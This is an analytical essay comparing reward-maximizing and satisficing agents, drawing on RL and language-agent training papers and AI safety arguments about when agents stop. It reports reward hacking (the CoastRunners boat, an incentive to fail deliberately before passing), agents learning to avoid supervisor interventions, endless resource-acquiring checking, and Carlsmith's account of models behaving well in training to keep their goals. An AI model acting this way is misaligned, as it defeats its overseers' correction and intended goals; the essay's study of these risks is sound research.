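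Under this rule, the agent has less to lose from a check when it expects to fail. Suppose a check raises the chance of a pass from p to p′ but reduces the reward for success from 1 to 1 − c. The check is worth doing when p′(1 − c) > p. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 justifies it only if c is below about 0.11, while an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 justifies it for any c below 0.5. So a maximizer should keep working on a doubtful repair and submit a promising one quickly. Golubev and colleagues, by contrast, penalized extra turns at the same rate in both cases.

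*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), about training agents to judge code, applies its penalty even more selectively. It penalizes a run only if the run scores at least 0.9, is long compared with other runs on the same problem, and comes from a group in which at least a quarter of the runs share the top score. These conditions exempt failures and rare successes on hard problems. In a comparison training run that applied the penalty all the time, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, but the success rate also fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, so the constant penalty had evidently removed some useful work.

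*Composer 2 Technical Report*, on a commercial coding agent, describes a penalty that grows more and more slowly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines text, tool calls and turns into one measure of effort, x, and charges

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where k and q set the curvature (this q is not a probability). Differentiating gives the cost of a little more effort, (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as x rises. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, further effort costs half as much at x = 3 as at the start. The aim is a model that answers easy requests quickly but can think for longer about hard ones. For a maximizer, this means that a check that would be too expensive early in a task may be worthwhile later.

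Some length penalties do not discourage additional turns. The software-repair training in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) gives the final patch a reward of 1 or 0 and penalizes responses longer than 2,048 tokens. The penalty applies to each response separately, so an agent can take many short turns without incurring it.

### Learning to stop by imitation

Many agents learn to submit before reinforcement learning begins, during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model to predict the next action in recorded runs. Golubev and colleagues ran their starting model ten times on each task, kept 6,548 runs that passed the tests, and trained the model on those. This raised its success rate on a standard test from about 11% to 20%.

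A successful recording typically ends with an edit, a few checks and a submit command. The model learns to submit after a similar history, and it never sees an example of work continuing after submission. This stage of training gives the model no reward to maximize and no aspiration level, only examples of where other runs stopped. The resulting model can resemble the agent in the ten-attempt task that followed a learned routine.

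Training on recorded runs can teach a model to stop even when its work is wrong. The Klear Team's *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes a fine-tuning set of about 66,000 software examples that excludes runs without a patch ready for submission. Also removing runs whose patches failed the tests made a negligible difference to the results. Without that second filter, the model is trained to submit both good and bad patches.

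Developers also influence the stopping point when they choose which runs to train on. Song and colleagues recorded runs by two stronger models, then discarded failures and anything longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens. As they increased the number of training examples from none to 60,000, the average test run shortened from about 115 turns to 94. Some of that drop must come from the model's improvement, because the share of issues it resolved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. But the filter may also have contributed, since it left no examples of successful runs longer than 100 turns.

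### How far the premise holds

The premise that reward ends once a success condition is met holds for AnyBody's pushing task and for the robot that Zaim and colleagues trained, but not for the reaching tasks that end when time runs out, where reward still depends on what the robot does after arriving.

Strictly speaking, success doesn't end the episode in the language-model training described here either. Only submission or a limit ends it. An agent may have a correct repair on turn 15 and keep working until turn 60, and a later edit may still break the repair. But the agent can earn nothing after submitting, and most of these rewards, unlike graded ones, give nothing extra for a repair that does more than pass. Song and colleagues note that many leading systems are closed, so published training methods may not be typical of them.

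The prediction for a maximizer therefore needs some correction. It stops when it expects another check to gain less reward than it loses, which may be well after its first passing solution or before it has one. A satisficer that submits once it is, say, 90% confident of a pass can stop on the same turn. The reply to the satisficing argument still holds when the agent ends the episode, but it has to compare the agents by how sure they are of a pass and how much reward they lose by checking, since neither can observe when it has succeeded.

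## Which reward rules make a maximizer continue past an acceptable solution?

A maximizer continues past its first acceptable solution if the additional reward it can earn outweighs the extra work. Binary reward gives the full amount for any acceptable solution, so only other reward rules leave more to earn.

To compare the reward rules, suppose the ten-attempt task stays open after a pass. As in the basic version, the agent keeps its solutions and attempts carry no penalty, and there is no discounting. The satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 behaves much the same under every rule, stopping at the first solution that scores at least 0.7, after 3.2 attempts on average. The maximizer's behavior depends on the rule.

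### The best solution counts

Suppose that the reward is the quality of the best solution at the end of the episode. The satisficer passes 97.2% of the time, with an average quality of 0.85. When it never passes, the best of its ten failures averages about 0.636. Its expected reward is therefore

$$0.972 \times 0.85 + 0.028 \times 0.636 \approx 0.844.$$

The maximizer uses all ten attempts, and the best of ten averages 10/11, or 0.909. The satisficer stops earlier but averages only 0.065 less. Chance can easily obscure a difference that small, since the satisficer would score higher 29% of the time if each agent did the task once. An agent that had already learned to submit after its first passing attempt, for example by imitating recorded runs, might therefore keep doing so if training under this rule were short or noisy.

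Researchers reward the best attempt when they want one excellent solution and don't mind many poor ones. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model on a single problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, then kept the best of the 25,600 results. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward R. They instead maximized

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

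where a larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that one method always scores 0.8, while another scores 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The first method has the higher average, and it also wins at β = 1, but the second wins at β = 20. One of their problems was to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The best kernel took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry. *CURIO* (2026) uses the same objective and adds a bonus for curiosity, because a large β can draw the model away from directions that score poorly at first but might lead somewhere.

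*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model trained to raise the expected best score among k attempts (max@k). The binary version, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. In the ten-attempt task, pass@10 is 0.972 and max@10 is 0.909. The training method credits each attempt with the best scores in the groups that contain it. It improved max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

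The results of both projects show that training can reward a model for its best attempt. But the researchers fixed the number of attempts in advance, so the results don't show that such a model would choose to make another attempt after a good one.

### Every further success pays

If each pass earns 1, however many came before it, the satisficer still earns 0.972 on average. The maximizer makes all ten attempts and earns an average of 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. The satisficer would earn more than the maximizer in only about 3% of single comparisons, so the evidence against stopping early is much clearer during training.

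The gap between the agents is about 31 times as large as under the best-solution rule, but the training pressure need not be. Suppose that each run is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's mean, as Golubev and colleagues did. In a large group with equal numbers of early stoppers and agents that use every attempt, the agents that use every attempt would average +0.35 under the best-solution rule and +0.70 under this one, so the pressure to continue would be only about twice as strong.

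Rewarding the total and rewarding the best single reward both make a maximizer continue, but they may lead it to act differently. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two agents in the same grid of rewards. The agent that maximized total reward always took the bottom row, for a total of 27.5. The agent that maximized its best single reward accepted a penalty of 8 to reach a square worth 9 in the top row, although this gave it a lower total of 26.8.

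In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tried both rules when training a language model to write GPU kernels over several turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program, with no upper limit, so a kernel as fast as the reference scored 1.3 and one twice as fast scored 2.3. A satisficer that accepted any correct kernel could stop at 1.3.

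Baronio and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a turn. One added the turn's own score to all later scores, discounted by γ per turn. The other used the highest of those discounted scores. With γ = 0.4, four correct kernels at the reference speed give the first turn a reward of 2.11 if the scores are added and 1.3 if only the highest counts. Under the second rule, a kernel on the next turn raises the first turn's reward only if it scores more than 2.5 times as much as the first turn's kernel. Adding the scores with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, and they chose it for their final model.

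The model trained over several turns and a version trained on single turns each produced a correct kernel for 82% of the test tasks, given 16 runs per task. The fastest kernel from each task's 16 runs was on average 1.10 times as fast as the reference for the multi-turn model and 0.85 times as fast for the single-turn model. Training over several turns therefore improved speed without making more tasks solvable. But every run lasted four turns in training and eight in testing, so the model never had the choice of stopping at a correct kernel.

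### Each step pays

An agent may also receive reward simply for continuing. Suppose each attempt gives a reward of 0.1 and submitting a passing solution at the end gives 1. Stopping at the first pass yields 1.30 on average, while using all ten attempts before submitting yields 1.97. A maximizer therefore continues, but it has no reason to improve its solution, because it would receive the same reward if it made the remaining attempts carelessly.

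OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race, but this one circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

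This agent would look like a failure to someone who wanted it to finish the race, but its policy earned more points than racing would have. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to a problem with reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, meaning they depend only on the change in some fixed measure of progress. With potential-based rewards and no discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started would earn no net extra reward for the trip.

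Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) created a similar incentive in *AgentConductor*, which trained a language model to organize a team of other models that write code. A turn earns 1.0 for a wrong answer and 1.5 for a passing one. The run ends at the first pass or after two turns, and the second turn's reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ. Passing immediately earns 1.5, while failing first and then passing earns 1.0 + 1.5γ, so a maximizer gains by postponing success if γ is above 1/3. Each turn can also earn a bonus for keeping the team small, which increases the incentive to take a second turn.

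A maximizer that could fail on purpose and then reliably pass would do so. The trained model chooses only how the team works together, so it may not have enough control to do this. Its final accuracy can't show whether it learned to delay, because a run that fails and then passes also ends with correct code.

### The goal has to be held

We can give the ten-attempt task a rule like that of the Farama Foundation's Reach task for robot arms, with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent has a passing solution in place. An agent that passes on the third attempt and keeps that solution receives 1 on that step and each of the seven remaining steps, for a total of 8. The maximizer and the satisficer both average 7.73 over all episodes.

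Their behavior differs if the solution needs maintenance. Suppose an unattended solution has a 10% chance of breaking on each step, and maintenance prevents this. After passing on the third attempt, an agent that quits gets an expected total of about 5.7, while one that maintains its solution gets 8. A maximizer therefore stays, and a satisficer may stay too if it aims to have a working solution rather than to have found one.

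Staying at the goal matters only if the rewards are added together. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) describes a chain of five states in which every move into the last state earns a reward of 1, including a move that stays there. Going to the last state and staying there is an optimal policy whether the agent maximizes its total reward or its highest single reward. But if it maximizes its highest single reward, it can leave after its first reward of 1 without lowering its result.

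### Reward is pooled over several rounds

Some developers let an agent attempt the same task several times and train it on the combined result. Their papers call each attempt an episode. But if an episode lasts until the agent can earn no more reward, the whole series is one episode, and whether a maximizer continues past an acceptable solution depends on the rule for ending the series.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model up to three rounds at a puzzle or shopping task and had it write a reflection after each failure. Success earned a reward of 1 in the first round, 0.6 in the second and 0.36 in the third. The series ended at the first success, so a maximizer and a satisficer would both stop there.

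Pooling instead changes what a maximizer does before it succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success in each round if it simply tries, but a 90% chance in each later round if it spends the first one exploring. Simply trying is worth 0.34 and exploring first is worth 0.57, so a maximizer explores first. Jiang and colleagues found that their method raised success rates on three tasks by 11 to 19 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

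Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put the emphasis on the last of three rounds. They rewarded each round by its improvement over the previous one. If the rounds score R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

Under this sum, an agent gains nothing from an early success that it cannot repeat in the last round. If the series continues after a success, a maximizer has to keep playing and may use the first two rounds to probe its opponent. In training, Yang and colleagues also discounted later rounds by a factor of 0.6, which gives the first round a weight of 0.4.

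The agent's success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 40.6% to 77.3% in later rounds. A task counts as solved once the agent has succeeded at it, so the rate can't fall as rounds are added. The increase shows that the agent solved some tasks after failing at first, but the rate doesn't measure what it did after an early success.

Suppose the ten-attempt task has three rounds, with a reward of 1 for passing each. An agent that quits the whole series after its first pass averages 1.00, and a maximizer averages 2.92. If only the last round is rewarded, that agent gets almost nothing on average and the maximizer gets 0.972. But a satisficer might treat each round as a new task, in which case it would match the maximizer under either rule.

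The table compares the rules in the ten-attempt task, assuming that the satisficer quits for good after its first pass.

| Reward rule | What the maximizer does | Average reward: satisficer | Average reward: maximizer | Does stopping differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best solution counts at the end | Uses all ten attempts | 0.844 | 0.909 | Yes |
| Every pass pays 1 | Uses all ten attempts | 0.972 | 3.0 | Yes |
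| Each attempt pays 0.1, and a submitted pass pays 1 | Uses all ten attempts, then submits | 1.30 | 1.97 | Yes |
| A passing solution pays 1 on every step | Finds a pass and keeps it | 7.73 | 7.73 | Only if keeping it takes work |
| Three rounds, ending at the first pass, with later passes worth less | Stops at the first pass | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| Three rounds, each paying 1 for a pass | Passes once in every round it can | 1.00 | 2.92 | Yes |

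### When the difference disappears

A graded score may have a ceiling. Bagirov and colleagues rewarded their coding model for the share of tests its program passed. This reward gives partial credit to programs that fail some tests but does not increase once every test passes. After that point, a maximizer has no more reason to continue than it has with binary reward. The reward can separate a maximizer from a satisficer only if it keeps rising above the satisficer's aspiration level.

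In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast GPU kernels, an open-ended goal, but capped the reward. There were four possible rewards: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it took at least 5% less time than the standard version of the program, and 3 if it also beat an automatically optimized version by that margin. They instructed the agent to keep working until its kernel was at least 5% faster than the optimized version. An agent that stopped there could be following instructions, maximizing reward or satisficing.

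Dai and colleagues used a ceiling because rewarding speed directly favored easy kernels and gave too much weight to extreme measurements. A model trained on the direct speed reward beat the optimized version on 60.4% of test tasks, compared with 96.8% for the model trained with the ceiling. The second model's kernels were on average 2.11 times as fast as the optimized version, far above what the top reward required. This doesn't show that the model kept working after reaching the ceiling, because a single rewrite can take a kernel from too slow for the top reward to twice as fast as the optimized version.

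A cost per attempt can have the same effect as a ceiling. If the best solution counts and each attempt costs c, a maximizer stops once its best solution reaches the quality z at which another attempt would gain only as much as it costs:

$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = c.$$

With a penalty of 0.02 per attempt, the maximizer accepts any score of 0.8 or higher. With a penalty of 0.045, its threshold is exactly 0.7, and it behaves identically to the satisficer. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.95 per attempt, the maximizer's threshold is about 0.724. It would try again after scoring 0.72, but 92% of first scores that reach 0.7 are high enough for both agents to stop.

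A constant penalty per attempt does not make a maximizer stop at the first pass if every pass earns a reward of 1. Each attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3, both before and after the first pass, so a maximizer makes all ten attempts if the penalty is below 0.3 and none if it is above. To make it stop, the designer has to reduce the reward for later passes or increase the penalty for later attempts. *ReAPO* (2026), a method for training models to retry failed reasoning problems, avoids the issue by minimizing the expected number of failures before the first success, so nothing after that success affects the objective.

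A deadline can also hide the difference between a maximizer and a satisficer, because a maximizer that would otherwise continue may have no attempts left. If the satisficer finds no acceptable solution before the last attempt, both agents stop on that attempt. This happens in 4% of episodes when ten attempts are allowed, 49% when three are allowed, and every episode when only one is allowed.

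## Would a maximizer ever be sure enough of success to stop?

A ceiling on reward removes a maximizer's reason to continue only if the agent knows it has reached the ceiling. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, the agent is never completely sure of this, so a maximizer with time to spare will keep checking its work.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to recount them, check that they all met the specification, and correct any mistakes. Then it could run more tests in case the earlier ones had missed something. Each batch of tests would be worth much less than the one before, but the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests unless some other action had a higher expected utility, meaning that it served the goal better on average. Bostrom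 concluded that even a very limited goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit.

In the Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) used an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score has a ceiling, and extra buckets earn nothing. But a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to become a little surer. It might keep pouring in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

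Soares's broom considers as many actions as it has time for and picks one with a relatively high expected score, rather than searching for the best possible plan. An agent can therefore settle for an imperfect plan and still never treat a less than certain chance of success as good enough.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose that utility is 1 if the agent meets its goal and 0 if it doesn't. Expected utility is then p, the agent's probability of having met the goal. As with the software-repair agents, a check is worthwhile if it raises p by more than the utility lost in making it. If p is always below 1 and checking loses no utility, any check that raises p is worth making.

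A small cost changes this quickly. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of success, and each check finds and repairs half of the remaining faults. The nth check then raises p by

$$\Delta p_n = \frac{0.001}{2^n}.$$

The table measures the cost of a check as a share of the value of meeting the goal.

| Cost per check | Checks a maximizer makes | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
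| One ten-thousandth | 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| One millionth | 9 | 1 in 512,000 |
| One billionth | 19 | 1 in 524 million |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero |

Cutting the cost of a check from a millionth to a billionth adds only ten checks. Checking goes on indefinitely only if it is free or its cost falls about as fast as its benefit. Bostrom expects something like this for a very advanced agent. Once it can build probes that copy themselves, it can gather resources from much of the universe by building and launching just one. Today's agents are nowhere near able to do this.

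The resources used for checking also have to matter to the agent. If its only goal is to make 32 paperclips, the electricity bill gives it no reason to stop checking, however much its owners mind paying. An agent with several goals would stop sooner, but only to use the resources for another goal, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that one insatiable goal is enough for the agent to use them all.

Doubt alone doesn't make a check worthwhile either. Bostrom notes that in standard models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision, so counting the paperclips is useful only if the agent can still fix a mistake. Suppose its goal is to have 32 paperclips on a desk at noon. After noon, it can't change the outcome, so it has no reason to check, even if it is only 90% sure it succeeded. Before noon, it may still check obsessively. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's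 later book, suggests that short time horizons also make long-term investments, such as building infrastructure, less valuable than working directly on the task.

One could instead tell the agent to stop when it is 99% sure. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that a machine could never be fully certain that it was 99% certain, and so would always have something new to check. But this regress arises only if the agent maximizes its chance of meeting the 99% condition. An agent that simply stops when its own estimate reaches 0.99 avoids the regress, even if the estimate is wrong. That agent is a satisficer whose aspiration level is a degree of confidence, so the instruction works only if it replaces the maximizing.

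### When the verdict is final

When an episode ends at success, an agent that maximizes reward has nothing left to check, because a passing solution gets a reward of 1 even if the grader was wrong. An agent that cared about the true quality of the solution might still have doubts, but the episode would end for it too. Stopping on a final verdict is therefore no evidence that the agent isn't a maximizer, even one that would check forever if it could.

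A maximizer can be sure enough of success to stop only if the verdict is final. If the task stayed open and a later test could cancel the pass, it would have a reason to keep checking its solution, and if someone could alter the recorded score, it would have a reason to guard the record.

Agents that decide when to submit their work can't be sure they have succeeded until they submit. A maximizer may still submit if checking again would lower its expected reward, as it could under the turn penalties in software repair.

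If an agent doubts its repair but submits it anyway, when it has time to run a useful test without penalty, it gives up reward that a maximizer would take. This is some evidence that it is not the kind of maximizer Bostrom and Soares describe. The evidence depends on the agent recognizing its doubt, because a maximizer that wrongly believed its repair was certain to pass would see nothing to gain from testing and would also submit.

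### Goals that reach past the episode

Even after a final verdict of success, a maximizer may have reason to continue if it cares about anything beyond the episode's reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith distinguishes the time span that training rewards from the time span that an agent's goals cover. He calls the first the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, this period could not exceed six months, because later events could not have influenced the training.

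The agent's goals may reach well beyond the episode. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, which might earn just as much reward in training. Similarly, a model given five minutes to solve a math problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, with no time limit. When the time runs out, the model can do nothing more in that episode, but its goal may still give it a reason to act if it later gets the chance.

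An agent that wants as many passes as possible over its whole existence may stop promptly in training. Suppose it has 1,000 attempts in total at problems like the ten-attempt task, and a new problem begins whenever it submits. It gets about 300 passes if it submits each time it passes, but only about 97 if it uses all ten attempts on every problem. So it would stop at the first acceptable solution every time to start on the next problem, even though there is no upper limit on how many passes it wants.

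Training discourages long-run goals only when pursuing them lowers reward. Carlsmith imagines the math model spending its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives a better chance of an eventual solution, and training would penalize that. Developers could also look for such goals by offering the coin collector a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it not to accept.

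Carlsmith warns that this method becomes less reliable once the model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins over all time might then refuse the trade so that training doesn't change its goal. For the same reason, it might stop on time even if it would rather continue. Carlsmith gave an explicitly subjective estimate of about 25% for the chance of such strategic good behavior in a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understood its situation and was trained by the standard methods of the time.

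Training can also encourage an agent to act for rewards that come after a run ends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which, each day, an agent could take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Two of the five agents shown for one algorithm gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores later days' rewards. The other three learned to take the 1. To know how far ahead training encourages an agent to look, one has to examine the learning algorithm as well as when the environment resets.

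An agent's limits also may not be measured in clock time. Carlsmith suggests that a model might learn to finish within 100 clicks or keystrokes because that was its limit in training. It is unclear how such a limit would carry over to work that lasts for days. Some goals may also not extend beyond the episode. For example, a model's goal might be to give an honest answer, regardless of what happens as a result.

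### Does training produce this kind of maximizer?

The agents that Bostrom and Soares describe have a single explicit goal and act on tiny changes in the probability of achieving it. Training may never produce an agent like that. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* notes that trying to get reinforced is arguably the strategy that training will reinforce most, so an agent might end up with reinforcement as its goal. But it also observes that this doesn't really happen with people or organizations, and that many other goals would also lead to high reward in training. Carlsmith considers it possible that a model's goals begin as a tangle of rules of thumb and competing impulses. An agent with goals like these might stop because a check has passed, as the agent with the learned routine does in the ten-attempt task.

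Training on reward also does little to teach extreme caution. Suppose one group of runs succeeds 97% of the time and another, which makes an extra check, succeeds 98.5% of the time. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error, a common rough standard for telling a real difference from chance, after about 780 runs of each kind. If the success rates are 99.9% and 99.95%, it takes about 24,000 runs of each kind. Training can therefore barely change an agent that stops at 99.9%. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how far training allows behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. An agent might still pursue the last fraction of a percent if it had learned a general aim of making success as likely as possible, but this reward would have done little to teach it that habit directly.

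Human hunger shows that a strong motive can subside once it is satisfied. Redwood Research points out that evolution made people care a great deal about food, and that most would lie or steal to eat if they had to, yet hunger causes little trouble where food is cheap. Few people who have just eaten keep checking whether the meal was nutritious enough. But evolution also produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now, as Carlsmith notes, even though it has never selected for effects that far ahead. Selection over a limited period evidently doesn't guarantee goals that are easy to satisfy.

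Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even deliberate training would be enough. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they imagine an expensive international effort to penalize an AI for doing more than a task requires. They predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not survive in a superintelligence. They argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. The prediction concerns systems far more capable than the agents discussed so far, and they support it with a general lesson from past research, not a specific experiment. It gives little reason to expect a present-day coding agent to keep checking endlessly.

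If Anyone Builds It makes a further argument that applies even if training does produce a satisficer. An AI that did just enough to finish the job and then stopped might find that the easiest way to do the job was to build a harder-working AI. It might also be willing to remove its own laziness, if that took little effort. The satisficer would still stop once it had a good enough solution, but the AI it built might not.

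## Does the ending rule by itself change what agents learn?

Researchers have trained agents on the same task, changing only how episodes end or how the learning algorithm values the ending, and the agents learned different behavior. Some agents seemed to have mastered a task but had only learned to reach an ending or to avoid one.

### Lingering and quitting

Much of the early evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behavior. In one popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second model called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D. Some programs computed it as −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others as log D, which is always negative.

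Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that these programs also gave terminal states a value of zero, often without anyone choosing to. Positive rewards therefore encouraged agents to prolong the episode, and negative rewards encouraged them to end it early.

To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, they fixed D at 0.5, so that the agent earned the same positive reward whatever it did. They trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls into a bad pose. Without any expert examples, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. But with positive rewards, a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

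In their three-state example, the move that the agent can repeat earns about 63% as much as the finishing move. With γ = 0.99, circling forever from the second state is worth

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.63}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 31,$$

while finishing is worth only 1.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by using the discriminator to set the reward for the state after the ending, instead of fixing that reward at zero. The expert's recordings all reach that state, so the discriminator can learn to reward it. A reward of x on every later step adds 99x to the value of finishing, so finishing is worth more than circling when x is above about 0.31. With this correction, the arm quickly learned its tasks from the human demonstrations.

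The correction gives every ending the same reward, which is a problem when only some endings are successes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared several reward rules in small grid worlds. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs. Agents with a constant reward had no expert examples to learn from. The "mixed-sign" rule allows both positive and negative rewards.

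| Task | What ends the episode early | Constant positive reward | Constant negative reward | Kostrikov's correction | Mixed-sign reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Locked room | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| Four doors | Opening any door, though only red counts | 0% | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| Two doors | Opening blue, which counts only after red | 0% | 0% | 70% | 91% |

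In the empty room, an agent with an incentive only to end the episode would look like an expert. With four doors, the same incentive led the agent to the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time during training. With two doors, the agent could end the episode by opening the blue door immediately, and it never succeeded at the task.

The effect also appears outside imitation learning. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout, where longer games bring more points. The study therefore removed the end-of-episode signal to test what curiosity alone could teach. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows theoretically that idealized agents seek their own ending when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive.

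### A bias that passes for skill

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tests. The agent can alternate between two states until a ten-step limit, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the other, EarlyTerm−. The best policy is therefore to stay until the limit in EarlyTerm+ and to leave at the first chance in EarlyTerm−.

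They trained three published versions of GAIL on expert demonstrations, with 15 runs of each version on each test. Two versions matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third version did the reverse. Anyone who had run only EarlyTerm+ would have concluded that two versions worked and the third failed.

An observer could wrongly infer satisficing in the same way. The third version left promptly in EarlyTerm−, as a satisficing agent might, but it also left early in EarlyTerm+, where staying would have earned more reward. Its behavior came from a bias in its learned reward, and the demonstrations had little effect on it.

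Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behavior. On these tests, it matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. The program compared clips of equal length without accounting for endings, so it gave them all the same reward. The agent was left with the program's random initial reward, which sometimes happened to favor the right behavior.

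### Endings that act as penalties

A more recent experiment set the task reward to zero and changed the agent's behavior through endings alone. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor with an emergency stop. They simulated the human supervisor with a program that had already mastered the task. In the standard version, the program intervened when the agent chose an action much worse than the best one available.

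The agent started with a policy learned by imitating examples. In further training, it normally received a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. The algorithm also rewarded it for staying close to its starting policy and for keeping its actions varied.

In a test on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward to zero throughout, even for interventions, so the agent should have kept its starting policy. But each intervention ended the episode, and the algorithm treated it as a terminal state worth zero. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate fell sharply.

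An agent can avoid interventions without landing. In another of their experiments, the supervisor intervened only when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

An ending can matter even when the reward is zero, because the agent's objective also includes scores for similarity and variety, which it can't collect after the episode ends. If the whole objective had been zero, stopping and continuing would have been worth the same. In the paper's idealized formula, the two scores cancel for an agent that copies its starting policy exactly, so ending the episode would not change that agent's total. Presumably they did not cancel in the training runs, so continuing was worth something.

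Even a small remainder would be enough. At 0.01 per step with γ = 0.99, an endless run would be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and an intervention would forfeit all of it. The experiment shows that endings can carry a penalty even if the designer sets no reward for them, but not that an ending can motivate an agent whose objective contains nothing else.

### Treating the ending as a time cut-off

Pronovost and colleagues avoid the hidden penalty by treating an intervention as a time cut-off. Let e be 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, and let s′ be the state the agent has just reached. With the normal reward of −e, the algorithm moves its estimate for the latest action toward one of these values:

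$$\text{true ending: } -e \qquad\qquad \text{time cut-off: } -e + \gamma V(s').$$

In the zero-reward test, −e disappears from both. With the remainder of 0.01, V(s′) is 1, so an action that triggers an intervention is worth 0 under a true ending and 0.99 under a cut-off, the same as an action that triggers no intervention. With a cut-off, the run still stops, but the agent no longer has a reason to prevent that. When the designer restores the reward of −1, the penalty for an intervention is exactly what the designer intended.

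*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between true endings and cut-offs the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent in a grid world with two goals learned the best policy for unlimited time, which is to always head for the more rewarding goal, only when the algorithm treated the time limit as a cut-off. The same treatment raised total reward by about 10% to 20% for the walking robots in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

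Treating the end of an episode as a cut-off can also be wrong. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (*ReBound*, 2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car that recovers by itself within a few seconds of hitting a wall. Treating a crash as a true ending ignores the reward the car could collect after recovering, and treating it as an ordinary cut-off ignores the time the car loses. On one simulated track, the car trained with cut-offs crashed in every test run, while the car trained with true endings crashed in 70% of them.

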